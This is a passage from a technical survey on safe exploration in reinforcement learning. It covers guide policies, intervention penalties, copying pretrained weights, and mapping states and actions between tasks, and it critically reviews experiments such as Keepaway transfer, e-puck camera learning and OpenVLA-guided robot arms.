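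In the table example, suppose a guide gives driving over the edge a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally among the other four actions. The log probability is about −4.6 for driving over the edge and −1.4 for each of the others. With β = 1, driving over the edge is worth about 3.2 less than any other action, which is more than three times the reward of 1 for reaching the parcel. With β = 0.1, the difference is only about 0.32.

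Yang and colleagues tie β to the learner's current safety by reusing the weight that SAC-Lagrangian puts on cost. This weight rises while the learner's estimated cost is above the budget and falls while it is below, so the learner imitates the guide less as it becomes safer. They compared this adaptive weight with a fixed one and with one that declined steadily. All three versions were about equally safe during training in the static environment, but the adaptive weight led to good returns sooner. SRATRL includes the same term and adjusts it the same way.

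The adjustment depends on the accuracy of the cost critic. If the critic wrongly predicts zero cost for an action that nobody has tried, β falls and the learner gets less help when it needs more. Control switch reduces this risk because the learner tries its own actions in every episode.

In states where the expert took over, EGPO (*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*) lowers the critic's value estimates for the actions the learner would choose and raises them for the expert's actions. This makes the critic less likely to overestimate an action's value merely because the data doesn't include its consequences.

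### Penalising the need for help

A learner can also exploit its guide. In EGPO, the learner could earn a high reward by always acting dangerously so that the expert would take over, but it would then fail when driving alone. EGPO therefore limits the expected discounted number of interventions per episode. A separate critic predicts future interventions, and the penalty on interventions rises when they exceed the limit. The usual way of adjusting this penalty was unstable, so EGPO uses a controller that responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess, and how fast the excess is changing.

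Xue and colleagues use a simpler penalty, subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward for the step just before the guide takes over. Suppose a dangerous move makes the guide take over and earn 10, while the learner could earn 6 by continuing safely alone. Without a penalty, the dangerous move looks better. Setting λ to 5 reduces the move's value to 5, so the learner does better by staying in control. Setting λ to 3 would reduce it only to 7, which is still more than 6.

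Li and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They credit each reward to the action the car carried out, even if the policy had proposed a different one. When the planner corrects an action, the policy learns to imitate the correction. A predictor estimates how much correction each action will lead to later, since a car that enters a bend too fast may need correcting several steps afterwards. The imitation and the predictor's estimates both influence the policy less as the predicted need for correction falls.

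With the corrections switched off, the full method drove safely to its destination in 100% of test episodes, compared with 86% without learning from corrections and 92% without the predictor, averaged over five training runs. The tests used the same 20 road layouts as the online training, but the researchers also tested a real vehicle on a course it had never practised. It succeeded in 95% of 20 trials, compared with 55% for the policy that only imitated a human driver. A tracking controller still handled the steering and speed in these tests, so the learned policy was not driving entirely by itself.

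### Why copying the guide's weights often fails

Starting the learner as a copy of the guide avoids the mismatch at least until the first update, because both visit the same states and choose the same actions. Uchendu and Xiao tried this with the simulated ant in a large maze, copying a pretrained policy into a new agent with an untrained critic. Performance dropped at once and never recovered.

This happens because the agent changes its policy to favour whatever actions the critic rates highly, and an untrained critic's ratings are arbitrary. If the critic ranks the five available actions at random, it has a 1 in 5 chance of rating the right one highest on any given square, and a 1 in 625 chance of doing so on all four squares leading to the parcel. The updates therefore replace good actions with arbitrary ones before the critic has learned anything.

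This can happen very quickly. *Policy Decorator* (2024) describes an experiment, which also used a new critic, with a robot arm that had learned to stack a red cube on a green one. After 100 updates, the arm could still grasp the cube but no longer placed it accurately. After 200, it struggled to grasp the cube at all. Because the arm earned a reward only for success, it then had almost no way to relearn the task.

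A trained critic doesn't solve the problem if it was trained on a different reward. In Yang and colleagues' tests, continuing from pretrained weights gave little benefit over learning from scratch and sometimes made the final policy worse, except for one algorithm in the simplest environment. They suspect that a critic trained on a reward for movement was hard to adapt to reaching a goal.

Keeping the guide as a separate, fixed policy prevents this loss, because bad updates to the learner don't change the guide. A designer can also keep the guide separate and start the learner as a copy of it. In one version of JSRL that Wang and colleagues examined, the learner starts this way and the original guide still controls the first part of each episode.

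### Protecting a pretrained policy

Researchers have since found better ways to build on a pretrained policy, such as delaying the updates. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a warm-up in which the pretrained policy collects new data before further training starts, so the first updates are less likely to overwrite what it learned in pretraining. However, according to *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024), no method that discards the original data can avoid an initial drop in performance in every environment.

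Another approach is to stop the critic from changing the pretrained policy at all. In Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EXPO*, the method works as follows:

1. A base policy, trained only by imitation, proposes several actions.
2. A small second policy makes a limited change to each one, to raise its estimated value.
3. The agent takes whichever original or changed action the critic rates highest.

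An untrained critic can do only limited damage here because it chooses among actions close to those the base policy would take. Dong and colleagues tested EXPO on 12 simulated tasks that gave a reward only for success. Although EXPO started with an untrained critic, its performance did not drop much when online training began, and on average it needed as little as a third to a half as much experience as earlier methods. Without the small changes to the base policy's actions, the agent often failed to improve on what it had imitated.

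EXPO keeps its original demonstrations and continues to imitate them. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found that continued imitation becomes harmful if the original data are gone. The policy then imitates only the agent's own recent actions, which cover far less than the original data. It stops proposing actions that the agent hasn't taken lately, so the critic never learns whether they were any good.

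One remedy is to freeze the pretrained policy and keep training the critic that chooses among its proposals. In a task where a robot arm moved two cubes, this led to 85% success after a million steps, compared with 40% when imitation continued throughout. For a simulated ant playing football, the corresponding success rates were 71% and 19%. Performance still collapsed when imitation continued at a tenth of its original strength.

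Freezing the policy worked only with policies that can represent several quite different good actions in the same state. With a simple policy that spreads its choices around a single average action, performance collapsed whether or not imitation continued. A critic can select only from the actions that the frozen policy generates.

These methods make a pretrained policy much less fragile, but the researchers measured success rather than harm. Choosing among several proposals can add risk while the critic is unreliable. Suppose a frozen policy proposes driving over the edge 1% of the time and the agent draws eight proposals per step. About 8% of steps would then include at least one such proposal, and if the critic wrongly rated it highest, the agent would choose it every time.

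## Translating states and actions between tasks

An agent can use a guide in a new task only if it can convert its state into the form the guide was trained on and carry out the action the guide chooses. Both are automatic when the guide and learner control the same robot with the same sensors, but not when the new robot has different sensors or controls, or when the new task contains more objects.

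The designer then needs a *state mapping* Ξ, which turns each target-task state into a source-task state, and an *action mapping* g, which turns each of the guide's actions into one that exists in the target task. If π_G is the guide's policy, its advice in target state s is

$$\pi_{G\to T}(s) = g\big(\pi_G(\Xi(s))\big)$$

If the guide gives probabilities, each target action receives the total probability of the source actions that g turns into it.

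Suppose a new robot on the five-square table also reports its battery level and can move right either slowly or fast. Ξ leaves out the battery level, and g maps "move right" to the slow move. A guide that moves right with probability 0.6 then gives the slow move a probability of 0.6 and the fast move a probability of 0. This matters little under π-reuse, because the learner can still try the fast move on its own steps. But under policy shaping, a probability of 0 rules the action out, so the learner can never move fast while the guide is in place.

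### Keepaway

Keepaway is a simulated football exercise in which a team of keepers tries to hold the ball on a 25-by-25-metre field while takers try to steal it. The episode ends when the takers win the ball or it leaves the field, and the reward is the time the ball stays in play. The keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to a teammate. With three keepers and two takers, the task has three actions and 13 state variables, such as the distance to the closest taker and the angle of the gap through which the keeper could pass. With four keepers and three takers, it has four actions and 19 state variables.

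Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, wrote a mapping between the two games by hand, matching each item in one game to the most similar item in the other. They also wrote a much looser mapping to Knight Joust, a board game in which a player tries to reach the far side without being touched by an opponent. The table shows part of both mappings.

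| 4 keepers against 3 takers | 3 keepers against 2 takers | Knight Joust |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the ball | Hold the ball | Move forward |
| Pass to closest teammate | Pass to closest teammate | Jump west |
| Pass to second closest teammate | Pass to second closest teammate | Jump east |
| Pass to third closest teammate | Pass to second closest teammate | Jump east |
| Distance to closest taker | Distance to closest taker | Distance to opponent |
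| Distance to third closest taker | Distance to second closest taker | None |

Taylor and Stone's team transferred a Q-function, so their state and action mappings both run from the target task to the source task. To value a pass to the third closest teammate, the agent started with the source task's value for a pass to the second closest. The keepers assigned these two passes the same value at first and learned the difference by playing. They still learned the larger game faster than keepers that started from scratch.

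A guide needs the action mapping in the opposite direction, from source to target, where one source action can match several target actions. Suppose the guide holds the ball with probability 0.5, passes to the closest teammate with 0.2 and passes to the second closest with 0.3. The target task adds a third teammate, and the hand-made mapping matches passes to both the second and third closest with the guide's pass to the second closest. The designer could split the 0.3 equally between these two passes, or give all of it to the second closest teammate, but then the guide would never pass to the third. Another option is to give every target action the probability of its source counterpart and rescale, but this raises the total probability of passing from 0.5 to 0.62 just because there is one more teammate.

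The state mapping has a similar gap, because it pairs 19 target variables with 13 source variables, leaving six source variables with two candidates each. Taylor and colleagues could copy what the Q-function had learned about one variable to both of its counterparts, but a fixed guide needs a single number for each input. The simplest choice is to drop the six new variables. The guide then gets no information about the fourth keeper, but it still gets some about the third taker, because variables such as the angle of a passing gap depend on whichever taker blocks it most.

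Even when the variables of two tasks match well, the game can work differently. Against two takers, both have to chase the ball, because a single taker can't win it from a keeper that shields it. A third taker is free to intercept passes, so a pass that was safe when the guide was learning may go straight to an opponent.

Earlier tests of policy reuse had changed only the reward. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Inter-Task Transfer Learning* (2010), Fernández, García and Veloso extended π-reuse to changes in states and actions. They distinguish *domains*, which have different states and actions, from *tasks*, which are different rewards within one domain, and define a mapping between the states and actions of two domains. The agent can then follow a guide from another domain by translating its current state, running the guide on it and translating the guide's action back. In several versions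 of Keepaway, policy reuse significantly outperformed a basic learner. Keepaway has no separate measure of harm, so this result is evidence only about performance.

### When a translated guide stays safe

Yang and colleagues give conditions under which a guide's safety carries over. Their theorem for SaGui assumes that both tasks have the same actions and that the source task's cost budget is no larger than the target's. It also restricts the mapping, which may merge two target states only if they have the same expected future cost, for every first action a and every policy π that the agent follows afterwards:

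$$\Xi(s)=\Xi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; Q^{\text{target}}_{c,\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\text{target}}_{c,\pi}(s',a)$$

The theorem concludes that any policy that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task. It relies on a lemma that the guide's expected future cost is the same in both. To prove the lemma, Yang and colleagues consider an agent that takes T steps in the source task and then switches to the target task, and they show by induction that its expected cost is the same for every T. The theorem then takes one line:

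$$Q^{\text{target}}_c(s,a) = Q^{\text{source}}_c(\Xi(s),a) \le d_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{target}}$$

The step from the source cost to the source budget is wrong as it stands. It requires the guide to stay within budget from every state and after every first action, but Yang and colleagues define a safe policy by its average cost from the start of an episode. Suppose the budget on the five-square table is 0.5 falls. A guide that never falls is safe, but if the robot first drives over the edge and the guide acts from then on, the expected cost is 1, which is over budget.

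The conclusion can still be proved by averaging the lemma over the starting states and the guide's own first actions. This gives the guide's expected cost per episode, which is the same in both tasks. The proof works only if each source state's starting probability is the sum of the starting probabilities of the target states that Ξ merges into it. The paper's formula uses a weighted average instead of a sum. If Ξ merges two target states that each have starting probability 1/2, the formula gives the merged state a starting probability of 1/2 instead of 1.

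A guide that is safe in its training task can be unsafe in a target task with a different distribution of starting states. Suppose the guide incurs an average cost of 0 from one starting state and 2 from another. If 90% of its training episodes start from the first state, its average cost is 0.2, well within a budget of 1. If the target task always starts from the second state, the average cost is 2, which exceeds the budget even though both tasks have the same states, actions and budget.

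Keeping the guide's average cost from the starting states within budget is not enough for SaGui's control switch, because the guide takes over wherever the learner first causes harm. The designer needs a guide whose expected cost is within budget from every state in which it might take over. Yang and colleagues aimed for roughly this in training. If safety is defined this way, the theorem no longer depends on the starting states. The theorem still covers only the guide acting alone, so any harm the learner does before the switch must be added.

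The condition on the mapping is stricter than it has to be. For example, two states might differ only in the goal's position, with the goal behind a hazard in the first and in the open in the second. A policy that drives straight at the goal has a higher future cost in the first state, so SaGui's mapping, which leaves out the goal, violates the condition as written. But the lemma requires equal costs only for policies that, like the guide, behave the same way in both states.

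Yang and colleagues construct the source task by averaging transitions and costs over the merged target states, and the proof also depends on this construction. The theorem therefore does not cover a simulator that models friction incorrectly. They acknowledge that the source task may provide no useful information about safety if the cost function changes or the agent visits different states.

#### A mapping that drops a hazard

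Suppose the middle square of the table has a trapdoor. It is open in one episode out of ten and stays open for the whole episode. If the robot falls through, the tether returns it to the square it came from. The learner has a sensor for the trapdoor, but the guide doesn't, so Ξ drops that reading. Both tasks have the same actions and a budget of 1 fall per episode.

In a source task built by averaging the merged states, each attempt to cross the trapdoor has a 10% chance of ending in a fall, regardless of the previous attempt. A guide that keeps moving right until it reaches the parcel falls an average of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, times per episode, so it is comfortably safe.

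In the target task, an open trapdoor stays open. The guide moves to the second square, then tries to move right and falls. The tether puts it back on the second square, where its translated state is the same as before, so it tries to move right again. It falls on all 19 steps after its first move. The average over all episodes is 1.9 falls, nearly twice the budget. In the bad episodes, an untrained robot acting at random would fall less often, averaging 5.75 falls (4 over the edge and 1.75 through the trapdoor).

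The actions, budgets and starting states here all meet the theorem's conditions, but the mapping does not, because it merges states in which moving right has different costs. A designer can check for this mistake by asking whether each variable the mapping drops could change the cost of any action the guide might take.

### Hand-made mappings and ways around them

According to Plisnier and colleagues, earlier studies that used transferred policies to guide exploration assumed that someone would provide the translation functions. Torrey and colleagues (2006), for example, suggested that a human observer with basic knowledge of the domain could match objects, such as players, between football tasks. They added that some transferred skills may be irrelevant or wrong, so the learner must be able to modify or ignore them.

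This advice is reasonable when the aim is faster learning. But when the guide takes over to prevent harm, the robot carries out the guide's action immediately, and the learner has no chance to find out that the translation was bad. A mapping that speeds up learning, such as the one from Keepaway to Knight Joust, may still be far from adequate for safety.

Plisnier and colleagues avoided the need to map states between tasks. Their guide had learned to steer a small simulated robot using eight proximity sensors, and the learner had to do the same task with a camera. The environment returned both the sensor readings and the camera image at every step of training, so each could use its own input. Both had the same five actions. This method suits a laboratory, where a robot can carry extra sensors until it has finished learning. It doesn't work for a robot that has to learn without them, and the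 guide can't step in after they are removed.

Other researchers restrict the problem so that no mapping is needed. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, note that much of the work on transfer between domains keeps the states and actions the same and changes only how the environment responds. *DADP* (2026) is a recent example. Its domains also share a reward. This restriction is deliberate and suits moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot.

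A mapping can also be partial. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes grouping each task's states into abstract states and transferring a policy wherever the two sets overlap. The transferred policy may not cover every target state, but it can still give the learner a useful start. If the guide is there for safety, the designer also has to decide what the robot should do outside the overlap, where the guide doesn't provide actions.

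### Learning the mapping from data

An algorithm can learn a mapping when nobody is able to write one. Taylor, Whiteson and Stone (2007), in *Transfer via Inter-Task Mappings in Policy Search Reinforcement Learning*, reported that learned mappings performed about as well as hand-coded ones. Learning a mapping is a problem for safe exploration, however, because the robot has to gather data from the target task first, and the guide can't protect it until the mapping works.

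#### Matching transitions and rewards

One way to learn a mapping is to compare how the two tasks respond to actions. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Gui and colleagues that learns to map states from target to source and actions from source to target, the directions a guide needs. It looks for mappings that make single steps in the two tasks correspond, and it doesn't require paired recordings. Chen and colleagues object that the method offers no performance guarantee and may fail to identify the right mapping.

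The tethered robot shows why this matters for safety. Waiting, pushing against the wall and driving over the edge all leave the robot on the same square, so an action mapping that swaps pushing with driving over the edge would match every transition. With that mapping, the new robot would drive off the table each time the guide pushed harmlessly against the wall.

Chen and colleagues' own method, QAvatar, also uses the target task's rewards. It learns a state mapping φ and an action mapping ψ, both from target to source, by reducing the *cross-domain Bellman error*:

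$$\Big|\,Q_{\text{source}}(\varphi(s),\psi(a)) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{source}}(\varphi(s'),\psi(a'))\big]\Big|$$

The error is small when the source task's values, after translation, are consistent with the target's rewards and transitions. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads to a state whose translated value is 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the action should have a value of 0.81. If the mapping gives it 0.5, the error is 0.31.

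QAvatar then trains the learner on a weighted combination of the source Q-function and a new one learned in the target task. The weights adjust automatically, so a source task that transfers badly shouldn't impair learning. In tests on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, QAvatar outperformed other methods for transfer between domains.

But rewards don't reveal the swap on the table either, because the two swapped actions have equal values. A designer could add a second error term for cost, but it would detect the swap only after the new robot had fallen at least once.

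The theory behind QAvatar assumes unsafe data as well. It requires that an episode can start in any state with any first action, which on the table includes driving over the edge. Its bound for relying on the source Q-function alone is also very loose. The average cross-domain error is multiplied by at least

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\mu_{\min}}$$

where μ_min is the lowest starting probability of any state and action together. The table has about 50 such pairs, so μ_min is at most about 0.02, and with γ = 0.99 the multiplier is about 100 million or more. An average error of one millionth would already allow a shortfall of 100, the largest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

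#### Undoing a change of sensors

A method from November 2026 requires no rewards from the target task. Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Undo*, assume that the two tasks are identical except for what the agent observes. Their algorithm, LUMOS, learns a state mapping that undoes the difference:

1. Draw a sequence of actions at random.
2. Work out the average and spread of the source task's observations after each action in the sequence.
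3. Run the same sequence several times in the target task and translate the observations with the current mapping.
4. Adjust the mapping so that the translated observations have the same averages and spreads, then repeat with a new sequence.

Suppose the guide's state is the robot's square, numbered 0 to 4 from the left, while the new robot's state is its distance in centimetres from the rightmost square. At the start, the guide's state would be 0 and the new robot's would be 80. After one move right, they would be 1 and 60. The only straight-line mapping that fits both pairs is 4 − y/20, where y is the new robot's state, and it is also correct for the other squares.

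Mahajan and colleagues tested LUMOS on simulated control tasks and Atari games. The source and target tasks differed in colours, frame of reference or sensors, and in some tests the source provided sensor readings while the target provided only pixels. LUMOS often came close to the best possible performance with about a tenth of the target data that learning from scratch required. They also proved that LUMOS needs less data than learning from scratch if the mapping is linear and the source task's best Q-function is linear in its features.

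An exact mapping between the tasks would preserve the guide's safety, because the guide would behave as it did in the source task. An approximate mapping might not preserve it. For example, if the guide turns the robot away 20 cm from an edge, but the mapping overestimates that distance by 25 cm, the robot will fall before the guide turns it.

Gathering the data is also dangerous. The action sequences are random and fixed in advance, so the robot can't react to anything it meets. On the five-square table, a five-step sequence contains one fall on average, and running the sequence ten times repeats any fall ten times. Mahajan and colleagues use sequences shorter than a full episode, but they do this to fit more of them into the same amount of data.

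A designer could make LUMOS safer by trying each sequence in the source task first and discarding any that causes harm. LUMOS already relies on both tasks responding to actions in the same way, so a sequence that is harmless in the source should be harmless in the target. On the table, about a third of five-step sequences would pass (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the new robot would never fall while learning the mapping.

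This filter would also leave the mapping with little data from dangerous states. For example, a mapping from camera images to distances might have no training images of obstacles close to the robot, so its errors could be largest when the guide has to brake.

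## Gains and losses measured in transfer experiments

A mapping lets a guide act in a new task, but only experiments can show whether its actions help. Researchers have tested guides from tasks with a different goal, map, game or set of sensors. Most of these experiments date from 2004 to 2019 and used small simulated worlds, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments are still worth reading because researchers recorded losses as well as gains, and because newer studies still omit some of the same measurements.

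### A new goal or a new map

Fernández and Veloso kept the map of their simulated office fixed and moved only the goal. They tested four guide policies separately, each perfect for its own goal, and averaged ten runs of 2,000 episodes. The robot earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so an episode that took 31 steps scored about 0.2 and a failed one scored 0.

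A guide whose old goal was in the same room as the new one raised the average score above 0.15 within 100 episodes and to about 0.2 after 400. Another guide for a similar goal raised it to about 0.15 after 500. Without a guide, a learner that always took the action it rated highest climbed slowly to almost 0.1, and an ε-greedy learner ended somewhat higher. With either of the two guides for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch.

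This is negative transfer, but the poor guides may have slowed learning less than the scores suggest. The scores come from episodes that include the guide's actions, and under π-reuse the guide takes about 20 steps of every long episode, however good the learner has become. If those steps only delay the learner, one that has learned a 31-step route reaches the goal after about 51 steps and scores 0.07 instead of 0.2. Fernández and Veloso did not test these learners without their guides, so it is unclear how much they had learned.

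Every guide was optimal for its own task, so poor training can't explain the losses. In a follow-up, Fernández and Veloso acknowledged that suboptimal guides could also affect the results, a possibility the original experiment did not examine.

In the Actor-Advisor study, the goal stayed where it was and the map changed. Plisnier and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 18 squares with five rooms and one-square doors between them. The agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. It lost a point per step and earned 100 at the goal, so the best route, which took 35 steps, was worth 65 points. An agent that wandered for the full 500 steps lost about 500. After training the guide on this grid, the researchers shifted two doors on the route and compared three agents:

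- one that learned the new grid from scratch,
- one that continued training from a copy of the guide,
- one that learned from scratch with the guide's softened advice.

The agent with advice learned much faster than the one without, while the copy had great difficulty adjusting. Plisnier and colleagues show these results as learning curves and do not give the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

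The copy probably struggled because it hardly ever tried anything new. The guide had trained until its choices were almost certain. If a copy takes its most likely action 99.9% of the time, and that action pushes against a wall where a door used to be, it will try another action less than once in 450 steps on average. With softened advice, an untrained agent that would otherwise choose equally among four moves takes the guide's preferred move 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. It drifts in the old direction but soon discovers that the door has moved.

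Madden and Howley (2004), in *Transfer of experience between reinforcement learning environments with progressive difficulty*, used a longer series of changes, with 15 mazes in order of difficulty. After their agent learned a simple maze, it summarised its experience as symbolic rules. These rules guided it in a harder maze until it had direct experience of that maze. It solved complex mazes faster than an agent that learned each one from scratch.

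Taylor and Stone (2007) explain in *Cross-Domain Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* that the rules set the initial Q-values of states the agent has never visited. They add that the method doesn't carry over directly to continuous tasks, where an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice.

A rule of this kind is only a first guess, but a wrong guess can cause repeated harm. Suppose the robot on the five-square table reaches a new square, and a bad rule assigns a starting value of 1 to driving over the edge and 0 to every other action. The tether returns the robot to the same square, and a fall carries no penalty. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, each fall then lowers the value by only 5%. A robot that always took the action with the highest value would keep falling until the episode ended.

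### Rules from simpler games

Taylor and Stone used rules from two much simpler grid games, Ringworld and Knight Joust, to guide learning in Keepaway with three keepers and two takers. In Ringworld, a player avoids a pursuer by standing still or running to one of two targets, and earns a reward for every step it isn't caught.

Once a player had learned its game, a standard program summarised its behaviour as if-then rules, and a hand-made mapping translated them for the keepers. Under one translated rule, a keeper passes to its more distant teammate if a taker is within 4 metres, that teammate has no taker within 12.8 metres, and the passing angle is at least 36 degrees. Taylor and Stone note that such a rule would be hard for a person to write from knowledge of the game alone.

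They tested three ways to use the rules:

- **Extra action.** The keepers get one more action, "do what the rules recommend". They have to choose it throughout the first 100 episodes and are free to ignore it afterwards.
- **Value bonus.** The action that the rules recommend gets a fixed addition to its Q-value, which later learning can cancel.
- **Extra variable.** The recommended action becomes part of the keepers' state. Again, they have to follow it for the first 100 episodes.

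The table gives averages over 20 runs. Episode lengths are in seconds, and the total is the sum of the average episode lengths at each hour of training.

| Source of the rules | How the keepers used them | Episode length at the start | Episode length after 40 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8 | 21.6 | 757 |
| Ringworld | Extra action | 11.9 | 23.0 | 842 |
| Ringworld | Value bonus of 10 | 11.5 | 22.2 | 814 |
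| Ringworld | Value bonus of 5 | 11.1 | 19.8 | 722 |
| Ringworld | Extra variable | 11.8 | 21.9 | 785 |
| Knight Joust | Extra action | 13.8 | 21.8 | 759 |

The best use of Ringworld's rules increased total reward by 11%. Knight Joust gave a bigger jumpstart but almost no gain in total reward, so a designer who compared only the first episodes would have chosen the wrong guide. Taylor and Stone suggest that Knight Joust's rules contain very basic knowledge, such as staying away from opponents, which beats random play but does not lead toward the best policy.

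Another test supports the suspicion that a jumpstart mostly reflects the guide's own actions. Taylor and Stone trained keepers for five hours, extracted rules from them, and gave the rules to new keepers in the same game, with ten runs per setting. Keepers with the extra action began at 14.0 seconds if they had to follow the rules for 100 episodes and at 7.6 if they never had to, compared with 7.0 for keepers without rules. The jumpstart also brought no overall benefit, since the total was 688 both with the forced episodes and without any transfer.

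Giving the rules too much weight hurt long-term performance. With a value bonus of 50, the new keepers began at 12.8 seconds and reached only 13.9 after 40 hours, while keepers without rules reached 19.4. The bonus was probably too large for learning to cancel in the time available.

Ringworld also had an unusual advantage as a source task. Taylor and Stone designed it to resemble Keepaway and set the chance of capture at each distance from how often real Keepaway episodes ended there, so building the guide required data from the target task. When they made the ring two metres wider, the jumpstart nearly vanished (8.2 seconds) and the total fell to 705, below the 757 without transfer. The standard errors are large enough that the difference from no transfer could be chance, but the benefit of the original ring was clearly gone.

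### A guide with better sensors

Plisnier and colleagues simulated an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in a square room with walls one metre long and an off-centre pillar. The guide and the learner had the same task in the same room, but the guide used eight proximity sensors while the learner used only a front camera, which made the task much harder to learn.

Both could stand still, speed up either wheel, speed up both wheels, or slow both down. The robot earned 1 point for speeding up both wheels, which drives it forward, and lost 1 when it was less than 10 cm from a wall. Each episode started at a random place and lasted 500 steps. The best policy was to circle the room without touching the walls or the pillar.

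#### Guided actions compared with imitation

The learner used an algorithm called Bootstrapped Dual Policy Iteration, which trains 16 critics and moves the policy a little toward the action each critic rates highest. Plisnier and colleagues gave the guide two possible ways in. It could influence the robot's actions through policy shaping, or it could influence the policy update:

$$\pi \leftarrow A\,\pi + B\,\pi_{\text{mix}} + C\,\pi_{\text{greedy}}$$

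Here π_mix is the policy-shaping mixture of learner and guide, and π_greedy puts all its probability on the critic's preferred action. The weight C is always 0.05, B is 0.95 times a setting t, and A is the remainder, so the three weights add up to 1.

Suppose the learner gives three actions probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the mixture is (0.35, 0.18, 0.47) and the critic assigns the highest value to the first action. Without the guide, one update lowers the third action's probability from 0.1 to 0.095. With t = 0.03, the guide's higher probability for that action raises it to about 0.106 instead. The change is small, but the algorithm updates at every time step.

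Plisnier and colleagues ran five settings, three times each:

| Learner's input | Guide influences actions | Guide influences updates |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity sensors | No | No |
| Camera | No | No |
| Camera | Yes | No |
| Camera | No | Yes (t = 0.03) |
| Camera | Yes | Yes (t = 0.01) |

Guided actions alone gave the best result with the camera, far better than learning without a guide. Guided actions with imitation came a close second. Plisnier and colleagues suggest that the guide's influence on the updates can do harm. That is possible, but the evidence is very thin. The difference is small and could easily be due to chance, as the results are curves from three runs, without a statistical test. The mixture also has a weight of less than 1% in each update at t = 0.01.

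The result also seems to conflict with their Actor-Advisor experiment on the table with the charging station, where an agent did better when its training took the guide's influence into account. The difference probably comes from the learning algorithms. The critics in the e-puck study can learn from any policy's actions, which ordinary policy-gradient learning cannot do, so the learner didn't need to correct for the guide's influence.

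#### Whose driving the curves measure

The comparison between guided actions and imitation has another weakness. If an untrained learner gives all five actions the same probability, the policy-shaping mixture is identical to the guide's policy, so the robot would drive as well as its guide from the first step. The score of a learner that only imitates depends on its own policy alone. Guided actions could therefore produce the highest curve even if the learner learned no more from them than from imitation.

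Plisnier and colleagues conclude that the camera robot is ready to work without the expensive sensors. The experiment makes this plausible, since the learner had plenty of good driving to learn from, but doesn't demonstrate it, because the sensors were still supplying data to the guide while the robot was being scored. A test with the guide switched off would settle the question, but they do not describe one.

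### A large pretrained model as the guide

More recently, researchers have replaced the small, specialised guide with a general one, such as a vision-language-action model. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Moroncelli and colleagues fine-tuned one called OpenVLA, which then succeeded in about 40% of attempts. They used it to give a learner occasional hints for up to 20% of the steps. The robot never carries out these hints, so the method is closely related to guided exploration but not an example of it.

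The experiments compared three learners on nine versions of simulated tabletop tasks, with six runs each. The first used PPO alone. The second also learned to match the size and direction of the model's suggested movements, and the third to match only their direction. Each cell of the table gives the success rate at a fixed point in training, chosen separately for each task, followed by the average success rate over all of training.

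| Task | PPO alone | Matching size and direction | Matching direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube, version 2 | 0% / 60% | 1% / 77% | 95% / 89% |
| Moving a cube to a target, version 1 | 45% / 70% | 87% / 73% | 39% / 72% |
| Moving a cube to a target, version 2 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 66% / 66% |
| Standing a peg upright, version 1 | 85% / 86% | 1% / 81% | 80% / 87% |
| Average of all nine | 34% / 62% | 35% / 59% | 78% / 78% |

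Matching direction gave the best averages by a wide margin. But the first number in each cell can be misleading. In the first row, PPO had no success at the fixed point but averaged 60% over the whole of training, so it must have learned the task not long afterwards. The guide therefore saved time on a task that PPO could learn without it. In version 2 of the cube-moving task, where PPO never succeeded, the guide may have made learning possible. Even there, the 95% confidence interval for the guided learner's success at the fixed point ran from 0% to 100%, so the runs differed enormously.

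Moroncelli and colleagues write that their method achieved higher success on every task, but their results at the fixed point in training include two exceptions, in the second and fourth rows of the table. The average over all of training supports the claim better, with the guided learner ahead of PPO on all nine tasks.

Moroncelli and colleagues also made episodes ten times longer in four tasks, so that rewards came later. The learner matched both the size and direction of the guide's occasional suggestions throughout training. By a fixed point in training, PPO alone had no success, while learners succeeded in 8% of attempts with a weak version of OpenVLA as the guide and in 40% with the fine-tuned version, so the guide's quality mattered here. In the tests where the learner matched only direction, which used shorter episodes, weak guides also sped up learning, and the researchers conclude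 that a guide's own success rate is not critical to that method.

Finally, the trained policies ran on a real robot arm without further training. In 20 trials per task, the arm lifted a cube 70% of the time, moved an object to a target 80% of the time and reoriented a peg 20% of the time. The fine-tuned OpenVLA model that had guided their training succeeded 47% and 40% of the time on the first two tasks. The trained policies had an advantage, though, because a separate vision program gave them the objects' positions.

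### What the scores leave out

These studies are hard to rank. Taylor and Stone's 2009 survey found that no existing measure of transfer suited comparisons between different domains, and that most researchers compared learning with and without transfer instead of comparing transfer methods. An 11% gain in Keepaway and a score of 0.2 in an office have no common scale. But the experiments can be compared on how harm affects the score and how much training the guide received.

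| Experiment | Effect of harm on the score | Guide's training |
|---|---|---|
| Office with a moved goal | None, beyond the time lost when a wall blocks a move | Until optimal, length not given |
| Grid with moved doors | None, beyond the time lost when a wall blocks a move | Until its choices were almost certain, length not given |
| Keepaway | Losing the ball ends the episode | 25,000 episodes of Ringworld or 50,000 of Knight Joust |
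| E-puck with a camera | 1 point lost per step close to a wall | Length not given |
| Robot arm with OpenVLA | A failed attempt counts as no success | Large-scale pretraining, then fine-tuning |

#### Reward as indirect evidence of harm

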